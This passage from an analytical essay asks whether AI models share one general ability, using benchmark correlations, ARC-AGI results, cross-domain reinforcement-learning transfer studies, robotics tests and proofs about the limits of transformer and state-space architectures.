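These correlations come from models of very different ages, and newer models are better at nearly everything, which can create a correlation where there would otherwise be none. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 on a coding test and 30 on a history test, while another scores 30 on coding and 20 on history. Of two models from 2025, one scores 80 on coding and 90 on history, and the other scores 90 on coding and 80 on history. Within each year, the model with the higher coding score has the lower history score, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.95.

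Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over the years and keeping only each model's distance from the line. The average correlation between the five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So time explains part of the general factor, but a model ahead of its contemporaries on one test still tends to be ahead on the others.

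One reason may be size, since some models have many more parameters than others released in the same month. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a public leaderboard with 19 sets of reasoning problems. The average correlation between them was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size.

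Size accounts for part of the correlation, but most of it remains after the drop from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns's other evidence is weaker. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tests had in common. A new analysis that took size into account produced two large factors instead, explaining 41% and 36%. However, it also stretched the scores near 0% and 100%, where a small difference can represent a large gain in ability. Stretching the scores without adding size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The number of factors a study finds can therefore depend on how it treats the scores.

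Model size could also make scores rise together. A realist could argue that extra parameters improve a single process of reasoning, which raises every score. But a larger model may instead have room for more separate skills, just as a larger library has more books on both chemistry and gardening.

Companies also train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a collection that covers science better is likely to cover law better too. Developers optimise models for many benchmarks at once, which has no parallel in Spearman's research because nobody designs children to do well on exams.

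### Is the factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already peaked. He grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate science. The first component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven models from the next six months, and 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards. His explanation is that companies all followed the same approach of larger networks and more data, then began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before they answer.

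The 64% figure comes from four models, so a single unusual model could have caused the drop, and Krakauer acknowledges that his statistical significance test cannot be applied to them. His better evidence is that the share across all five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77% between the two earlier periods, which had seven models each.

Ceiling effects could also have weakened the correlations, because the leading models were approaching full marks on several of these benchmarks. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences come more from luck and errors in the answer key, and luck on one test doesn't predict luck on another.

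Krakauer also removes the general factor from the scores and correlates what is left. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. What is left adds up to about zero for every model, so a model above its average on one test has to be below it on others. If the five tests were equally related, the correlation between any two after this subtraction would be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

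After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). Each pair may draw on its own group of skills, partly separate from the other's. The first correlation was unstable, though, falling from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next.

### People on the same scale

A single scale ranks language models fairly well, partly because the models resemble one another, but it fails when people are included. On GPQA Diamond, capable people without training in the subject score about 22%, no better than guessing among four options, while the best models score above 90%. On abstract visual puzzles, most people get nearly everything right, and many models have done badly.

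If ability lies on a single scale, whoever has more of it should have the higher expected score on every test. The puzzle scores therefore imply that people have more ability than those models, while the science scores imply the opposite. Changing the estimated difficulty of the tests doesn't resolve this conflict, because a harder test lowers everyone's expected score without changing their order.

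A September 2026 extension of the index, not made by Epoch AI, therefore has four scales, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long computer tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. It ranks models alongside nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. In late August, the best models ranked above all nine groups in science, but on puzzles they ranked above only the average adult and were roughly level with skilled non-specialists.

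Four scales predicted held-out scores much better than one scale did. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, so the method needed extra assumptions, such as that experts do at least as well as non-experts on every scale. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. The data support more than one scale but don't show that there are exactly four.

Models and people can also fail at the same task for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues had both play a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had already opened, and with a record of their moves they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on a hard version that used pictures. Adding a written description to the picture raised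 GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained no new information about the game.

Across the study's three kinds of test, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse on the same versions as people did. The comparison included only 11 people, but the result fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning that human patterns of ability may not carry over to machines.

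Leading models also differ more than a general factor might suggest. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. At controlling a simulated robot with two arms, Fable scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was behind both at programming but ahead of both at office workflows. Gaps like these are compatible with a general factor, which describes a tendency across many models and tests.

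### Puzzles that people find easy

The best-known evidence that AI lacked some general ability came from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019. Its makers design each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the first two versions, the solver works out a rule from a few visual examples and applies it to a new one. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

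*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the number of actions a player needs as a measure of how efficiently it learns, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence. The score for each level is based on the square of the ratio of a skilled beginner's actions to the model's. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. At launch, people had solved all 135 games and no leading model scored as much as 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

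The gap closed within the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the reasoning-preserving software, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

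Some of the original gap came from how the tests were run. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the games. This puzzled its developers because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, including any plans it had made. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, the score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

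Some of the progress may also come from training on this kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the games in July, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a researcher's private set of similar games. In a Witness game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with training on similar games, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained.

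A model doesn't need to be generally capable to do well at these puzzles. Faisal mentions a program trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It scored 36% on the public ranking for the second version, above the previous year's winning score on the private ranking. A high ARC score is therefore weak evidence of general ability by itself. It is stronger evidence when the same model also does well on very different tasks.

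### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and each requires its own work. Customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them, and the scores still rise together.

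The deep world matches the common-mechanism claim, and the contingent world is close to what pluralists expect. AI history has examples of both. Early language models learned only to predict text but beat specialised programs at many language tasks, while AlphaGo could play only Go.

Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic worked hard on programming, but that alone did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. But they might do this even if the training also improved other abilities, since a company that sells software to accountants cares most about accounting.

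Factor analysis can detect only differences between models, so more studies of the same kind won't settle whether their abilities rise together. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate test questions by the abilities they require, points out that an ability which all models have, or all lack, cannot appear as a factor. When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out, the leading models scored between 0.00% and 0.37%. Including the games in a factor analysis of those models would have added almost no information, although the games exposed a large gap between models and people.

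The ADeLe Team defines 18 abilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, and rates how much of each a question demands. It then uses these ratings to predict which questions a model will answer correctly. In tests of 15 models on unfamiliar kinds of task, the method ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong 73% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that a detailed profile is useful, but since the researchers chose the 18 abilities beforehand, it doesn't show that those abilities are separate inside the models.

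Epoch AI proposes a better test. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model has trained on it, and check whether its scores follow general capability. The scores should do so in the deep world, even though no developer was aiming at the benchmark, but not in the contingent world. The models would have to be of similar age and size, or the test would have the same problems as the earlier studies.

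The tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted from clinical psychology come fairly close to this, and the results are mixed. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But scores on one test, a set of pattern puzzles in pictures, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average, and of 0.87 with scores on the second version of ARC-AGI among the six models that had taken both. This looks more like a separate skill at visual puzzles. With so few models, both results are uncertain.

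It is also hard to know what is unusual for a model, because companies seldom reveal what they trained it on. Researchers may also pay most attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would make abilities look more separate than they are.

Even if today's scores look the same in both worlds, future progress would differ. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement separately, so AI keeps getting better at everything only while the money and training data last. A skill that nobody wants or trains for should lag behind in that world, but in the deep world it would improve anyway. A more direct way to tell the two apart is to train a model in one domain and measure how its abilities in others change.

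## Does training in one domain improve abilities in others?

The models in the benchmark studies differed in size, age and training data, but an experimenter can remove these differences by starting with a single model. She trains a copy on mathematics alone, gives the copy and the original the same coding test, and compares their scores. If the copy scores higher by more than chance would explain, the mathematics training caused the improvement. A correlation between benchmark scores can't show this, because it would also appear if developers worked on both subjects.

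Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and the program awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for that problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

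If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Which subjects help which

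Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. Results were similar for the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The model improved at mathematics, coding and science even when it trained on other domains. It improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what code will output without running it) unless it trained on them directly. Even in mathematics and coding, training on other domains helped mainly with the easier tests.

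Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found much the same with a newer, smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and 5,000 problems per domain. The logic problems are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles come in 36 other types. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to each test score.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
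| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve its performance on the puzzles. If both subjects depended on one ability and training raised it, training on either should improve the other.

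The improvement in the science column is no evidence that the model learned any science. The test is GPQA, on which guessing would score about 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, probably because it often failed to give its answer in a form that the marking program could read. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on games written out as text, and its algebra score rose from 24% to 46%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra to 53% and geometry from 1% to 23%. They suggest that games teach a model to satisfy several constraints at once. But game training hardly taught the model to play, raising its score on an unfamiliar game only from 0% to 3.3% in a separate experiment. Answer formats also complicate the results, because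 some of the early progress in training came from learning to lay out answers correctly, which is useful in every subject. Training on either algebra or games also lowered scores on ARC puzzles by about 2 points.

*SPIRAL* (2025) gives better evidence that training on games can improve other abilities, because it tracks particular patterns of reasoning. Models played simple games against themselves and improved at mathematics without seeing any mathematics problems. Late in training, they worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a bet. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that a model can also win games by learning rules such as "King beats Queen", which are no use outside the game.

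Ways of working seem to transfer more than knowledge of a subject. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. For example, before a probability problem that calls for working backwards, a model might train on other probability problems or on geometry problems solved by working backwards. Sharing a method helped more than sharing a topic in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11 points in one version of the experiment and 14 in another. Methods like these are narrower than general intelligence but broader than a school subject, so the result is consistent with both the realist and pluralist views.

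Which subjects help which also varies from study to study. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training in every other domain improved mathematics, but mathematics training did little for the other domains. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics training helped every other domain, and training on database queries made mathematics slightly worse. That paper compares guaranteed limits on performance instead of scores, and nine of its twelve pairs of domains showed an improvement.

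### When training does harm

Training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on either a general collection of mathematics problems or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Each kind of training more than doubled the model's average score on logic puzzles, from 9% to over 20%. But its average coding score fell from 67% to 61% after the general collection and to 30% after Countdown.

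The fall to 61% combines two test scores that moved in opposite directions. The score on HumanEval rose from 70% to 82%, while the score on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, fell from 65% to 39%. A model that had forgotten how to program would not have improved on HumanEval. The model saw three worked examples before each MBPP question and none before HumanEval questions, and Li and colleagues found that changing the template around a question between training and testing could severely lower scores. Some of the harm may therefore have been to how the model handles formats. A version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions lost about as much after training on the general collection (73% to 66%), but far less after training on Countdown (73% to 71%).

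Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked at a wider range of subjects. They first compared 18 published models with the models their developers had started from. Models trained only on code gained 9.49 points on coding tests and 15.44 points on mathematics. Models trained on code, mathematics or both did not improve on average (−0.27 points) on knowledge-heavy tests in fields such as law, finance and medicine.

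Published models differ in many ways besides their training domain, and their results vary widely around the averages. The five code-only models ranged from a loss of 6 points on coding to a gain of 30. Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, coding or knowledge-heavy reasoning. None of the three copies improved significantly on the other two domains taken together. Mathematics training helped with coding, but losses on knowledge questions outweighed that gain. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge questions, so it did not mainly learn the subject matter.

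*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar imbalance in several models. Training on open-ended conversation, with another model judging the replies, also greatly improved reasoning and coding. Training on problems a program can check improved conversation much less. Companies that train only on such problems may therefore be missing some gains in reasoning and coding, as well as some abilities that a program can't check.

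The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 41% in science. When they reversed the order, it scored 25%, the same as guessing. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that a model trained on mathematics before conversation scored 9.6 points lower in conversation than one trained on conversation alone. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this kind of competition between tasks in favour of specialisation.

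Training on several domains at once avoids most of the damage. A model trained on Cheng and colleagues' mixture of six domains usually did as well in each domain as a model trained on that domain alone, although the mixture also contained six times as many problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several domains with one trained only on mathematics. Of 30 competition problems, the broader model did better on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on 3.

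### The same mathematics, taught in two ways

How far mathematics transfers also depends on how a model learns it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating correct solutions written by a larger model.

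| Test | Before training (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Imitation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The two copies did about equally well on this mathematics test, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved its other skills. Imitation trains a model to write more like someone else, whereas reinforcement learning selects among the model's own attempts. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and word choice much less than imitation did.

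Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested models trained by reinforcement learning or imitation on five component skills, including calculation, recalling facts and checking for errors. Reinforcement learning kept the five fairly balanced. Imitation often improved one or two but made others worse than before the training, which could not happen if all five were the same ability. Neither method much improved performance on tasks that need little reasoning.

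### New abilities or old ones?

Some cross-domain gains appear suspiciously early in training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer terminal would respond to typed commands. Its score on that task rose by 14 points. It also improved by about 12 points at predicting the results of web searches and software work, which it had not practised at this stage. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to acquire such knowledge.

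Another explanation is that the model could already do these things, but unreliably. Pretraining covers nearly every subject, and later training may draw out abilities the model gained from it. Suppose a nervous pianist knows a piece by Bach and a piece by Chopin, and a month of performing the Chopin cures her nerves. She will play the Bach better too, but she had already learned it before that month.

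In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random and incorrect rewards contain no useful information about mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability already. Shao and colleagues later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding a meaningless passage to the question raised the score by 19.4 points without any training.

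*Spurious Rewards* explains that random rewards have an effect because GRPO limits how far one update can change the model. The limit works unevenly and favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Qwen's existing habits happened to be good for mathematics. Random rewards did not work on other families of models. Olmo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when the rewards were correct.

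Researchers disagree about what the random rewards bring out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that they lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers to test questions it saw in pretraining. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can also help when no test questions have leaked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the more basic criticism that training in such studies should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt. If researchers underestimate the untrained model, almost any training will seem to help.

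This is a serious problem for the evidence on transfer, because Cheng, Yang, Stojanovski, Li, Huan and their colleagues all relied mainly on Qwen models. The few comparisons with another model family show different results. When Stojanovski and colleagues gave similar mathematics training to a Qwen model and a Llama model of about the same size, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on a standard mathematics test and the Llama model gained 1.1. But Hu and colleagues' mathematics training lowered a Qwen-based model's scores outside mathematics by 1.8 points and raised a Llama model's by 1.4, so results from Qwen models do not always overstate transfer.

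*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on pretraining. It applied reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of development. Early copies barely improved at school mathematics, even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and some of the latest also reached high accuracy with random rewards.

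Researchers can look for new abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves one in 80% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 40%. But with 64 attempts, the untrained model has a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model's average chance is 50%. Training has made the model more reliable and reduced the range of problems it can solve.

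Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose untrained version caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. The trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage over the untrained version throughout. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, training expanded the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve. They conclude that training mostly draws out abilities the model already has in subjects that pretraining covered well, and is more likely to create new ones in other subjects. That would explain why almost any training improves performance in mathematics, which isn't true of logic puzzles.

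Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that we can't answer the question without knowing what the model could do beforehand. In experiments with small models, some could reliably carry out every step of a task but never learned to combine the steps, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Under the advantage formula, there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. A modest number of worked examples was enough for the models to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning could then build on those successes. So a model can master every part of a skill without acquiring the skill itself, contrary to what a strong version of the common-mechanism claim might suggest.

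The effect of reinforcement learning on a model can depend on its earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and increased its success rate both when it had 1 attempt and when it had 32. When the model had first learned by imitation, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable at what it could already do.

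If pretraining connects subjects, a model without it should transfer poorly between them. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports on models that learned mathematics or coding from worked solutions without first being trained on ordinary language. They reasoned coherently in the subject they had learned but failed at the other. These models learned by imitation, which also transfers poorly in other experiments, so the lack of pretraining may not be the only reason they failed.

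The experiments therefore support the transfer claim less strongly than their headline numbers suggest. When training on mathematics improves a model's coding, it may only have made the model use its existing coding skill more often. But most of the transfer may happen during pretraining, before these experiments begin. To find out, researchers would have to remove a subject from the pretraining data, train a large model from scratch, and see what else it was worse at.

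### From text to a robot

Going from language to controlling a robot seems like a much bigger jump than going from algebra to coding. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

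Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or handling a conveyor belt. All nine models got full marks for walking around a warehouse. But none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. They had great trouble grasping things. Whenever a robot got a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms.

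The models wrote code that told the robot what to do rather than moving its joints directly, and a separate controller kept it balanced. So the test partly measures programming and planning, which these models had been trained on extensively. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller already trained to move the robot. How a model is connected to a robot can matter as much as which model is used. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate at standing bottles upright from five in ten to ten in ten.

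It is also unclear whether this is transfer. The final scenes were new to the models, but OpenAI employs roboticists, and outsiders don't know whether it trained GPT-6.2 Astra on other simulated robots. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out less than three months before the test and scored 46 out of 100 with partial credit, compared with 71 for the newer model. Either general progress or a few weeks of practice with robots could have produced that gain. The test does show that one model can now write software and also get a humanoid through many simple physical tasks, which matters to someone worried about broad competence wherever the skill came from.

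### Generalists against specialists

If general ability were all that mattered, a sufficiently strong generalist would beat specialists in their own fields. Cheng and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, with Open-Reasoner-Zero. Both were made from the same Qwen2.5 model, but other researchers had trained Open-Reasoner-Zero mainly on mathematics.

| Test | Six-domain model (%) | Mathematics specialist (%) |
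| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 50.6 | 55.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 90.9 | 84.3 |
| Zebra puzzles | 45.2 | 0.5 |

The specialist outscored the generalist in mathematics, as pluralists would expect, but also in science. Its near-zero score on zebra puzzles shows that being good at mathematics can help very little with some kinds of logic. The generalist's advantage on these puzzles came from having trained on them, so it is not evidence of transfer.

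GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robotics tasks, ahead of models built specifically to control robots, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It did this by specifying the gripper's positions, but it paused for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, which is too slow for most real work.

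Astra's victory depended on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well when a task needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths, and a couple more precision tasks might have put one of them first.

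## Do different architectures reach the same abilities?

GPT-6 Astra and the specialised robot models differed in training as well as design, so their opposite strengths don't show how much design mattered. The transfer experiments can't show this either, because they used only transformers, such as Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo-2. If realists are right that one process underlies intelligence in every system, quite different architectures should develop much the same abilities when they learn from the same data. Pluralists expect each architecture to keep its own strengths and weaknesses.

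### Three ways to process a text

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, each attention layer computes three new lists from every token. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. To process the latest token, the layer scores every token so far by multiplying the latest token's query by that token's key. A softmax operation exponentiates the scores and scales them into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the values. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the layer mostly copies the value of the token with the highest score. Another kind of layer then processes each token separately, and the model alternates between the two kinds many times before it predicts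 the next token.

A transformer stores keys and values for every token in the text, so its memory use grows with each token. The computation grows faster, because the model compares pairs of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 pairs, and a text of 10,000 contains about 50 million.

A recurrent network instead updates its fixed-size summary, called its state, once per token. In a state-space model such as Mamba, a modern relative of the recurrent network, the update has this form:

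new state = A × old state + B × token

A controls how much of the old state the model keeps, and B controls what the token adds. The model then discards the token. In older recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), the state also passes through nonlinear functions, so the computer must process the text one token at a time. The state-space update uses only multiplication and addition, so the computer can calculate many steps at once during training.

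*Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in memory use between a transformer and a Mamba-type model, each with about a billion parameters. The transformer's stored keys and values took up 128 mebibytes after 1,000 tokens and 2,048 mebibytes after 16,000. The Mamba-type model's state took up 32 mebibytes at both lengths. Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, use an amount of memory in between.

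A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. It predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some, and predicts the rest again until no blanks remain. It works on a draft of the whole answer, so each prediction can use the words on both sides of a blank. According to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), a model of this kind learned to follow instructions and to pick up new tasks from examples, although many people had believed these abilities depended on left-to-right prediction. Diffusion models can also do better than left-to-right models when data are scarce and training has to repeat them. But they still use attention, so they differ from ordinary transformers mainly in the order in which they write.

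### Five balls and a fixed number of layers

With unlimited time and memory, many of these designs could run any program. Real models have a fixed number of layers, which makes some simple tasks hard. One is tracking a ball in a row of five as someone swaps their positions. If they swap positions 1 and 3 and then positions 3 and 5, the ball that began in position 1 ends in position 5. If they make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends in position 3, so anyone tracking the ball has to follow the order of the swaps. Working out whether a light switch is on after 100 presses is easier, because it only requires counting the presses.

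Researchers call these tasks state tracking. A transformer does many calculations in parallel in each layer, but it can do only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. Computer scientists have proved that this confines it, when it predicts a single token, to a class of highly parallel problems called TC⁰. Following five balls through any number of swaps is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, which most experts believe is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the balls through sequences of every length. The same difficulty arises in tracking the variables in a computer program, or chess pieces when the record gives only the squares they moved between. With four balls there are shortcuts, and the problem is in TC⁰.

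Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that the state-space model Mamba and its predecessor S4 have the same limit as transformers, even though they carry a state from one token to the next. A traditional recurrent network with a single layer does not have this limit. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor. These multiplications have the same combined effect in any order, so they don't help when order matters.

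A small change removes the limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer whose update can mix the numbers in its state. Under the original rule, one possible update replaces two numbers with their average, so (3, 7) becomes (5, 5), which erases their difference. Doubling one term in the rule turns this update into a swap, so (3, 7) becomes (7, 3). In tests with five program variables, a recurrent network with the doubled term was nearly perfect however many swaps the program contained. Without the doubled term, accuracy after 128 swaps was 22%, hardly better than guessing.

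Transformers can get around the limit by writing out their reasoning. The proofs apply only to a single pass through the layers, which produces one token. If a model writes down the position of every ball after each swap, each new line requires only a short calculation from the line before, and the model can carry out more steps in sequence by writing more text.

Extra layers also help. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) cites proofs that the number of layers a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. The transformer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one rearrangement is left. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one more. A deep transformer could in principle follow very long sequences this way, but it may not learn to do so in training. In Merrill and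 colleagues' tests, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the sequences grew.

### What a fixed memory can hold

Written reasoning can't restore information that a model has already discarded. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that has to repeat a string of arbitrary tokens after reading it. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000), so specifying 1,000 tokens takes about 15,600. After a recurrent model reads the string, the only information it still has about the string is in its state. If the state holds fewer than 15,600 bits, there are more possible strings than possible states, so some strings must leave the model in the same state. The model will then give the same answer for all of those strings, and that answer can be right for only one.

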